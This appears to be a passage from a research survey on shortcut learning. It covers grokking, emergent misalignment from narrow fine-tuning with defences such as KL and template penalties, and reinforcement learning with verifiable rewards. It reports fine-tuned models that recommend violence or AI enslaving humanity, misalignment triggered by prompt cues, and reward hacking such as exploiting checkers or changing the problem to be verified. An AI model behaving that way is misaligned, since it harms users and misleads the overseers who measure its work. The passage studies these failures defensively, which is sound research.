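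Training on unbalanced data first and balancing the groups later might work better. Qiu and colleagues found that networks learn the shortcut and the intended rule in largely separate sets of neurons, and keep the shortcut even after they have learned the intended rule. Retraining the last layer on balanced data then improves accuracy, mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut's neurons. On Waterbirds, pretraining already serves as the first stage, which may be why balancing works so well there.

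### Finding the intended rule and losing it again

Stronger weight decay made networks less likely to keep the intended rule. Chou and Hoang raised it from 0.1 to 0.4 and repeated the runs in which the shortcut was right on 90% of examples. Of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks, 21 reached 100% on the shifted test at some point, nearly as many as the 23 with weaker decay. But 15 of the 21 then fell back to behaving almost exactly like the shortcut, and only 6 kept the intended rule. The success rate is therefore 70% counting every run that ever found the rule and 20% counting only those that kept it. Some networks also fell back with weaker decay, so the percentages in the main table overstate the share of runs that would still pass at the end.

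The cause is unclear. Once a network gets every example right, its gradients become small, but weight decay continues to shrink the weights, which might damage the computation until it fails. Networks can also lose a general rule without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports this happening after about 10 million updates, compared with the 60,000 updates in Chou and Hoang's runs.

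### Modular addition

Weight decay appears to have the opposite effect in Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues' *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), where it helps networks replace memorization with a general rule. The researchers trained fully connected networks to add two numbers from 0 to 30 and give the remainder after division by 31. They used 60% of the 961 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The data contain no planted shortcut, so a network can either memorize the training pairs or learn to add. Networks often memorize first and learn the general rule much later, a delay called *grokking*.

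The researchers kept the mix of examples the same and varied the learning rule, their term for the method of computing each neuron's learning signal together with the optimizer that turns those signals into weight updates. All the networks fitted the training pairs. Those trained using ordinary gradients with Adam, Muon or several other optimizers also learned the general rule. Test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 passes in networks trained with *feedback alignment*, which replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random numbers, and in networks trained with an optimizer that kept only the sign of each gradient.

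In Sager and colleagues' explanation, the weights can change in some directions without affecting the answers on the training pairs. Weight decay gradually removes weight in those directions, and with it the remains of memorization, but a learning signal that isn't a true gradient can keep putting weight back. At the end of training, the average size of this leftover weight was 5.3 to 8.5 for methods that generalized and 26 to 135 for methods that only memorized. However, it did not predict which runs of the same method would generalize.

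The training method also determined how many neurons the network used. If $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The measure of how many neurons a layer uses equals the number of neurons in the layer if their outgoing weights are all the same size, and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. A network trained with Adam on ordinary gradients used about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong signal raised the number to about 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. With ordinary gradients, some neurons received signals too weak to offset weight decay, which shrank their weights until they hardly affected the output.

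Yet every method that generalized produced the same algorithm. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and adds the angles. Sager and colleagues fitted this formula to the outputs of the 154-neuron and 254-neuron networks, using only the training pairs, and the formula alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. It explained only 57% and 42% of the variation in the networks' output scores, respectively, but the rest differed between random starts, so there is little sign that the networks share a second algorithm.

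Networks that use the same algorithm can still differ in how quickly they learn a new task. When Sager and colleagues retrained such networks on subtraction, the 154-neuron network needed 640 passes to reach 90% accuracy. The 254-neuron network needed 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 a new network needed. Much of the smaller circuit's advantage came from its nearly unused neurons, which were available for learning the new operation.

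## Making a fine-tuned language model learn a narrow rule instead of a broad one

The networks in the parity tasks started from random weights and had to learn every rule from scratch. A pretrained language model already has many behaviours, and fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small specialized dataset, can strengthen a behaviour that also affects its answers on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In some of these answers the model recommended violence, and in one it proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

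Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data, and that doesn't come from a loss of capability. A model that is trained on bad medical advice and only gives more bad medical advice doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a model that produces nonsense.

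### Two rules for bad medical advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why models don't learn only the task in the dataset. They had GPT-4o write harmless questions on a topic such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the wrong answers. Every model became broadly misaligned, as measured by eight open-ended questions about other subjects.

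Two rules fit a dataset of bad medical advice. The narrow rule is to give bad advice on medical questions and answer others as before. The broad rule is to behave badly on every question. Both rules produce the same behavior on the training examples and on any new medical question, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart. In preliminary experiments, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

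### Why good advice on other subjects wasn't enough

Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't produce the narrow rule, even though such advice contradicts the broad one. With five examples of good advice for each example of bad medical advice, the model still became broadly misaligned. With a higher proportion of good advice, it learned neither rule well. General misalignment reached 0% only at about twelve good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

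One likely reason is that good financial advice contradicts the broad rule only for finance. A model can fit these examples by learning an exception for finance and keeping the broad rule for subjects the dataset doesn't cover. The good examples may also have little effect on the weights, because the original model already gives such answers a high probability.

Mixing harmless examples with harmful ones can also teach a model to behave badly in general, but only when something in the prompt resembles the harmful examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers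 were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer inside a code template.

### Penalizing changes outside medicine

Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrow rule by penalizing changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. They used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

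$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50%. With the fine-tuned model as $p$, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. Swapping the models gives 0.37, so the result depends on which model is $p$.

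If $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the fine-tuned one, the objective has the form

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{medical}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{other}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on bad medical advice. For the second, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as parallel ones on subjects such as finance, and computed the divergence over both correct and incorrect answers. The penalty therefore acts directly when the model makes a bad financial answer more likely, whereas training on good financial advice never shows the model that answer.

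The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. This showed that the model could represent the narrow rule and that training could find it. However, the penalty strength $\beta$ had to be high. Some models trained with weaker penalties also scored 0% on the general questions, but scaling up their weight changes from fine-tuning made them broadly misaligned. They had learned the broad rule too weakly for it to show in their original answers.

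### Efficiency, stability and influence

The team compared the two rules in three kinds of fine-tuning, all at the middle layer of the 48-layer model. The smallest was a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so the layer uses $W_0 + AB$. The rank is the number of columns in $A$. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 26 million weights, while LoRA trains about 10,000 at rank 1 and 330,000 at rank 32.

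- *Efficiency* is how low the loss gets for a given size of weight change. The team rescaled each solution to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical data. The narrow rule typically needed a larger change, and its best loss was still higher than the broad rule's.
- *Stability* is how well the rule withstands noise. The team replaced the trained weights $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y$, where $y$ is random and at right angles to $x$. The narrow rule's loss rose faster in all three set-ups.
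- *Influence on pretraining text* is how much a weight change of a given size alters the model's predictions on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. The broad rule had more influence.

The method partly explains the efficiency result. The narrow model's objective included a second term, so one would expect a somewhat higher loss on the first. The size and noise comparisons are more informative. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't tested whether the measurements predict how a model will generalize from a new dataset.

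The three results may also have a single cause, which a calculation with two weights can illustrate. Let a score represent the model's tendency to give a bad answer, and suppose training must raise it from 0 to 1 on medical questions. Every question contains a common signal of size 2, and medical questions also contain a medical signal of size 1. If the weights on these signals are $u$ and $v$, the score is $2u + v$ on medical questions and $2u$ on all others.

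| Solution | $u$ | $v$ | Length of weights | Medical score | Score on other subjects | Medical score with noise, $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 or 1.19 |

The shortest solution spreads most of the bad behaviour to other subjects and affects every kind of text. It is less than half as long as the narrow solution and barely changes under noise. These results depend on the common signal being the larger one. If its size were 0.5, the shortest solution would give other subjects a score of only 0.2.

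The calculation also shows how mixing can fall short. Suppose the training data include good advice on $K$ other subjects, each with its own signal of size 1, and the score must be 0 on all of them. The shortest solution keeps some weight on the common signal and cancels its effect on those subjects with negative weights on their own signals, so a subject outside the training data still scores $4/(5+4K)$. This is 0.44 with one added subject and 0.09 with ten, so mixing works better when the added examples cover more subjects. A KL penalty on the same few subjects would leave the same gap, so the calculation doesn't explain why the penalty worked better than mixing.

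### Removing the penalty

The team then removed the KL penalty from models that had learned the narrow rule and continued training on bad medical advice. The steering vector and the LoRA models all returned to the broad rule.

When penalized training converges, the prediction loss still has a gradient towards the broad rule, but the penalty's gradient cancels it. If the penalty is removed, training moves the model towards the broad rule. In the calculation above, each step of default training changes $u$ twice as much as $v$. Starting from the narrow solution, the score on other subjects rises from 0 to 0.8 by the time the medical score reaches 2.

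The narrow medical rule depends on continuing the penalty, whereas Liu and colleagues' networks stayed at a poor rule after training on random labels. A developer who later trains the model on the same kind of data without the penalty could lose the narrow rule. The experiment doesn't show that unrelated training would have this effect. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually produced the narrow rule, so the reverse change is also possible.

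Other reports of easy reversals call for caution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to become well behaved again after a few good examples, but much of the effect came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. It largely disappeared once the lengths matched.

### What the penalty costs

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several methods that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. Their KL penalty used the customer's own training data, so it opposed the behaviour the customer wanted as well as its spread. They also tried adding 5% of ordinary, harmless examples, either at random or by selecting those whose answers misaligned models found much less likely than the original model did. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers for Qwen2.5-7B,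 from one run each:

| Training | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Legal data: general questions | Legal data: legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Random harmless examples | 4.4% | 52.0% | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 0.8% | 21.7% |

The selected examples came close to producing the narrow rule, which Soligo and colleagues had failed to achieve by mixing. A small number of harmless examples may have been enough because they covered a wide range of requests, but the model and the medical data also differed from theirs. The general questions could also miss misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data, as with the fish recipes.

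The KL penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. The model with default training solved 30% to 38% of these problems, while the penalized model solved at most 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with few speakers, the penalized model did slightly better than the default one. The penalty therefore seems to do most harm when the task requires answers to which the original model gives very low probability. A penalty computed only on other subjects, as in the medical experiment, wouldn't interfere with learning the new task so directly.

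*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a model trained on another model's outputs. Raising the KL penalty from zero to 5 cut misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6% but lowered accuracy on the intended task from 99.9% to 87.6%. Penalizing movement along one internal direction reduced misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, though this requires identifying the direction first.

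Researchers studying *selective generalization*, the problem of keeping the useful effects of training without the unwanted ones, found trade-offs with all seven methods they tried. In an experiment with bad medical advice, a KL penalty on about 300 harmless conversations worked better than adding those conversations to the training data. They also trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, users proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always correct, so "check the answer" and "agree with the user" fit these examples equally well. The model got better at arithmetic but also agreed more often with wrong answers, including ones about medicine and capital cities. Examples of disagreement about capital cities did little to stop it from agreeing with wrong divisors.

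### Behaviour attached to the chat template

The common signal in the two-weight calculation was hypothetical, but in chat models an obvious candidate is the fixed template that software wraps around each question. The template usually includes a standard instruction before the question and markers around it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, propose that fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the new behaviour in response to these shared parts, so the behaviour also appears on unrelated questions.

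Researchers fine-tuned models on bad financial advice and measured alignment on a scale from 0 to 100. Replacing ten tokens (words or pieces of words) in the opening template with similar ones raised Qwen2.5-7B's average alignment score on general questions from 39.7 to 73.2, while replacing ten tokens in the question itself lowered it to 36.7.

Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing part of the model's internal activity. At each position in the text, a transformer computes vectors called keys and values, which attention uses at later positions. The opening template comes before the question, so its keys and values are the same whatever the user asks. Replacing them with the original model's raised the score on general questions to 86.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.8 to 90.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's score on financial questions rose too, from 22.8 to 70.0, so its bad financial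 advice had also depended heavily on the template.

Their remedy is to keep these vectors close to their original values during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(\frac{\lVert k_t^{(l)}-k_{t,0}^{(l)}\rVert^2}{\lVert k_{t,0}^{(l)}\rVert^2}+\frac{\lVert v_t^{(l)}-v_{t,0}^{(l)}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{t,0}^{(l)}\rVert^2}\right).$$

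Here $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ is the set of template positions, $k$ and $v$ are the keys and values, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. For Llama fine-tuned on bad legal advice, the narrow rule should give a high alignment score on general questions and a low one on legal questions:

| Training | General questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Good advice on other subjects added | 64.1 | 15.3 |
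| KL penalty on the training data | 66.5 | 19.5 |
| KL penalty on other subjects | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| Template penalty | 85.6 | 27.7 |
| Same penalty on the question | 91.0 | 79.0 |

The template penalty limited the spread most while still letting the model learn to give bad legal advice, though the model learned this somewhat less than with default training. The method also worked on a harmless behaviour. After Llama learned to answer factual questions with a single name, its answers to general questions averaged 17 words without the penalty. With the penalty, they averaged 187 words, and the factual answers stayed short.

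The opening template can't be the whole cause, because misalignment still spread in some models when Zhao and colleagues removed the template from training. It apparently spread through the markers after the question. Misalignment also spread mainly through those markers in Qwen3-8B, where restoring the opening template had no effect. Training seems to tie misalignment to whichever shared part of the prompt is convenient, so protecting one part may not be enough to stop the spread.

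### Is the broad rule a shortcut?

The unwanted rule here is too broad because the model ignores the condition that the question must be medical. In most cases of shortcut learning, the network's rule is too narrow, as with the classifier that missed cows on beaches.

The broad rule still fits the definition of a shortcut. It works on the training data and on new medical questions, but it fails on the general questions, which serve as the shifted test because they break the incidental regularity that every question is medical. Like other shortcuts, it is also easy to learn. For a model that already represents bad behaviour in general, the broad rule probably has a shorter description than a rule with a condition attached. But the data alone don't make the broad rule wrong. Developers rely on the same tendency to generalize when they train a model to be honest on a few subjects and hope it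 will become honest on all of them.

Fine-tuned models tend to give less harmful answers to prompts that are further from the fine-tuning data, so "behave badly in general" is a simplification of the rule they learn. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this distance using the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. The format of the training data also mattered. With the same content, examples written as code caused about half as much misalignment on average as examples written as advice.

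Researchers also disagree about whether models trained on different datasets share one internal representation of the broad rule. Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction of misalignment from each of several models and found cosine similarities above 0.8 between them. Li and colleagues found a similar value between the directions learned from medical and financial advice, but an average of −0.04 between those learned from medical advice and insecure code in Olmo. Removing the insecure-code direction made the medical model more misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, although the same operation on the weight gradients barely changed it. Because the directions may differ between datasets, a method that targets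 them may work for one dataset but not another.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

LoRA might favour the broad rule because it leaves little room for learning a condition. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B with rank-32 LoRA and with all its weights free to change. The rates of misaligned answers to general questions were:

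| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

When models were trained on insecure code, full fine-tuning almost eliminated the spread of misalignment, and raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 64 reduced it from 10.4% to 1.3%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small update lowers the loss most efficiently by strengthening an existing tendency to misbehave, while a larger one can build a separate mechanism for insecure code. But the higher-rank models also reached a lower training loss, so rank may not be the only cause. The pattern didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, where misalignment stayed low at every rank.

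Extra capacity made little difference when the training data was bad medical advice, so LoRA can't be the general cause of emergent misalignment. Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules. No run had meaningfully better general alignment than another at a similar or lower training loss, though all the runs used LoRA.

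Drake and Eberstadt note that Soligo and colleagues also found broad misalignment after full fine-tuning of 12- and 14-billion-parameter models on harmful advice. But the preliminary comparisons of efficiency and stability used only steering vectors and LoRA. LoRA gave similar results at one layer and at every layer, but these comparisons don't establish that the narrow rule would still need a larger change, or be more fragile, if training could adjust every weight.

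## Why reinforcement learning can only strengthen rules that are already tried

Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model an answer that it would almost never give by itself, because the training data contain that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If none of its attempts follows the intended rule, the reward cannot strengthen that rule.

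### Comparing attempts within a group

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two ways to compute the reward. A program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code, or a second model trained on human preferences can score it. Training with the first kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples $G$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ at the same problem $x$ and compares their rewards $r_i$. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) writes its gradient as

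$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\hat\sigma + \epsilon}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to attempt $y_i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one attempt out of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets a weight of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26.

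If all $G$ attempts in a group earn the same reward, every $r_i - \bar r$ is zero and the gradient vanishes, so the model learns nothing from problems it always fails or always solves. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, this happens in a share $p^G + (1-p)^G$ of groups. In one experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups contained only failures at the start of training. A KL penalty still acts on such groups, but it only holds the model near its original behaviour.

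When every attempt in a group fails, the gradient is zero because the baseline is the group's average reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), which calls this missing signal "gradient starvation", compares rewards with a fixed reference instead, so a group of failures makes all the failed attempts less likely. On school-level maths problems, accuracy with groups of four was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a group-average method. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, at 85.8% compared with 81.7%. But a failure only identifies an answer to avoid. If training lowers one answer's score in a softmax, the other answers gain probability in proportion to what they already had, so a very rare answer gains very little.

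### A common shortcut and a rare intended rule

Suppose a checker accepts both a shortcut, which the model uses in 5% of its attempts, and the intended rule, which it uses in 0.1%. In a group of 16 attempts, a behaviour with probability $q$ appears at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^{16}$, which is 56% for the shortcut and 1.6% for the intended rule, or about one group in 63. Training therefore reinforces the shortcut many times before it first reinforces the intended rule.

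The shortcut's lead also grows. Take a simplified model that has a separate adjustable score for each behaviour and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If $J$ is the average reward, the expected push on behaviour $i$'s score, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

$$q_i\,(r_i - J).$$

Both behaviours earn a reward of 1, but training reinforces the shortcut 50 times as strongly because the model uses it 50 times as often. The log ratio of their probabilities grows at the rate $(q_{\text{shortcut}} - q_{\text{intended}})(1-J)$. As $J$ approaches 1, nearly every attempt uses the shortcut, the rewards within each group become equal, and learning stops. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that expected reward depends on the total share of accepted answers, regardless of how many are correct.

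Real networks share weights between problems, which complicates this picture. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that training strengthens wrong but accepted answers that many prompts share and weakens those that few share, although the direction can depend on the step size. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A behaviour's starting frequency also doesn't determine how soon it takes over. In *SimHack* (2026), some models that exploited the checker more often before training took longer to reach the point where they exploited it most of the time, and changing the learning rate, the order of problems or the number of attempts altered the outcome. The calculation for groups of 16 predicts which behaviour gets a signal first, but not when or whether that behaviour will take over.

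Researchers also disagree about how far this kind of training can extend a model's original abilities. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites results from two maths benchmarks in which only 0–1% of problems were solvable by the trained model but not by the original, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. This suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more reliable. But training can also change which behaviours a model tries. Strengthening a first step can make a second step common enough to appear in later attempts, provided that attempts with the first step earn more reward than those without it.

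### Credit for intermediate progress

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested rewards that make this distinction. If $O$ is the reward for the final outcome, $\Phi$ measures progress and $\beta$ sets its weight, the total reward is $R = O + \beta\Phi$, and its variance within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero. Training then gets a signal only if some attempts made more progress than others.

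This worked for theorem proving. A proof-checking program, Lean, verified each step and counted the remaining goals, and the model received credit whenever the count fell. Li and Shi trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on algebra problems, with five runs per setting. The averages below exclude runs they stopped because training became unstable.

| Model and optimizer | Reward | Training rounds to 90% success | Unstable runs |
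|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, Muon | Outcome only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 billion, Muon | With progress credit | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion, Muon | Outcome only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion, AdamW | Outcome only | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion, Muon | With progress credit | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |

The stable runs all ended near 100% success, so the credit made training faster and more reliable without raising the final score. Single runs were misleading, since an early pilot showed a 2.4-fold speed-up but the effect reversed when Li and Shi repeated the same configuration.

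Another task required four file operations in a row, which the original model completed about 8% of the time. With the outcome reward alone, 65% of updates came from groups of failed attempts that all received the same reward. A method that discards such groups and samples new ones reduced the share to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many attempts. Progress credit reduced the share to 8% with no extra attempts.

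### Why software repair gave no signal

For software repair, a natural measure of progress is the fraction of hidden tests that a repair makes pass. Li and Shi examined 48 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench. Two thirds had only one failing test, so the fraction was the same as the final outcome. On the rest, they sampled 156 attempts from a 30-billion-parameter model, and all scored zero. When $\Phi$ does not vary, progress credit adds nothing to the gradient, however large $\beta$ is.

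They got this result before doing any training, and they recommend that others also sample a few attempts from the original model and measure how much the progress score varies within groups. In their experiments, the credit helped where the variation was large and did nothing where it was zero. There is little evidence about intermediate amounts of variation, because most of the small training runs meant to test them failed under both rewards.

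A short trial can also miss rare partial successes. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, 156 attempts that all score zero rule out a partial success rate above about 2% with 95% confidence. At a 2% rate, about a quarter of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one partial success, so a longer training run might find a signal that the trial missed.

Rewarding other steps did change the model's behaviour. On a different set of repair tasks, Li and Shi gave an 8-billion-parameter model credit for running tests and making edits, and penalized it for repeating failed commands. Productive actions per attempt rose from about 1.5 with the outcome reward to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the model still fixed almost no bugs. It already ran tests and made edits occasionally, so the reward could make these actions more frequent, but there were no successful repairs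 to reinforce.

In one task with a hidden precondition, the model had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The original model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule, and every method that used only rewards ended with no successes. After Li and Shi added one demonstration of the correct steps, the model succeeded on all the held-out tasks.

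### Penalties and the shortcuts they create

Some shortcuts break a rule that doesn't affect the outcome, such as the rule against calling a customer outside business hours. An outcome reward can't discourage these shortcuts, but a program can often detect them. Li and Shi penalized destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories, on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Violations per attempt fell from 3.71 to 0.66. Success rates were about 10% with or without the penalty, so the benefit hasn't been tested on a model that usually completes its tasks.

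Penalties can also create shortcuts. When Li and Shi penalized invalid proof steps and gave no reward for finishing, success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because a model can avoid the penalty by attempting nothing.

Rewarding partial progress has a similar weakness. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training with a reward that rises in stages as a program builds and passes verification. By the final checkpoint, the reward on training problems had risen to 0.752, but the reward on held-out problems had fallen to 0.539. The model could earn reward by making real progress, but also by exploiting details of the prompt or changing the problem to be verified, so a rising reward did not show which of these it had learned to do.

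### Policies that agree on the training inputs

Even if the model tries the intended rule often, the reward may not favour it. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, state this as a proposition about *policies*, which assign probabilities to the possible answers for each input. The training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{train}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],$$

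where $\pi$ is the policy and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of training inputs. Two policies that give the same answer probabilities on every training input have the same $J$, because no other input appears in the formula. If the training inputs make up a negligible part of a continuous space of possible inputs, infinitely many rules match the intended one in training and differ from it on a nonzero share of inputs in use. If something then selects the simplest of the best-scoring policies, a shortcut simpler than the intended rule will win.

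Tang and colleagues stress that the proposition is about what the objective can distinguish and doesn't imply that training will find such a shortcut. It also isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since position and shape tied in the same way in the star-and-moon task.

A second proposition applies when a share $m$ of test prompts ask for an answer format that never appeared in training. If rewards range over an interval of length $\Delta$, two policies with the best possible training reward can differ by $m\Delta$ in average test reward. For example, if rewards are 0 or 1 and a fifth of the prompts ask for the new format, the policies can differ by 0.2.

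They tested this kind of failure on models that answer questions about images, by rewording the instructions around each question. The table shows the average change in accuracy over seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| GRPO, one prompt template | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| GRPO, five templates | −1.1 | −0.9 |
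| Tang and colleagues' method | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The largest drop was on questions about pathology images, where the first model's accuracy fell from 48.1% to 41.4% after ordinary GRPO, but only from 49.3% to 48.5% with the new method.

The method uses the same five templates but changes the reward. An ordinary checker gives zero both to a wrong answer and to a right answer in the wrong format. The new reward is +1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for the wrong format, plus a small bonus based on meaning. Training also makes slight changes to the model's internal representation of the instructions, chosen to lower the reward, and penalizes the model if these changes alter its predictions.

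It is unclear how much each part of the method contributes. On the exam benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 0.6 points with the full method and by 0.0 without the search. Tang and colleagues treat this difference as noise. None of the methods worked well when the questions changed more. When the test turned multiple-choice maths questions into open ones, accuracy fell by about 47 to 49 points with every method, and also without reinforcement learning.

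### Reaching a score and reaching a rule

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give a formal definition of reachability in terms of scores:

$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathfrak{A}$ is a specified family of training procedures, $B$ is the budget, $U$ is the randomness in training, and $J$ is now the task score. Reachability is the best expected score that any procedure in the family can achieve within the budget.

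A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning is a poor guide to its accuracy afterward. Mao and colleagues took two saved copies of the language model OLMo from different points in its pretraining, both with 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

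A shortcut can earn the same score as the intended rule on an ordinary test, so reaching a given score doesn't mean a network has learned the intended rule. Measuring $J$ on a shifted test would help, but the definition also averages over runs. An expected score of 50% could therefore come from some runs that learned the intended rule and others that always gave the wrong answer.

Mao and colleagues' own results show such a split. They used random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct, to train an OLMo copy that started at 13.5% accuracy. Across eight runs, accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points, to about 40%. But four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged below 20%.

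Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so gains from them fit the view that training strengthens abilities the model already has. But the sampled attempts explain only part of these gains. When Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later copy of a model on identical attempts with identical random rewards, the best run from the earlier copy reached 9.5%, compared with 80.0% for the later one.

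### Shortcuts in learned rewards

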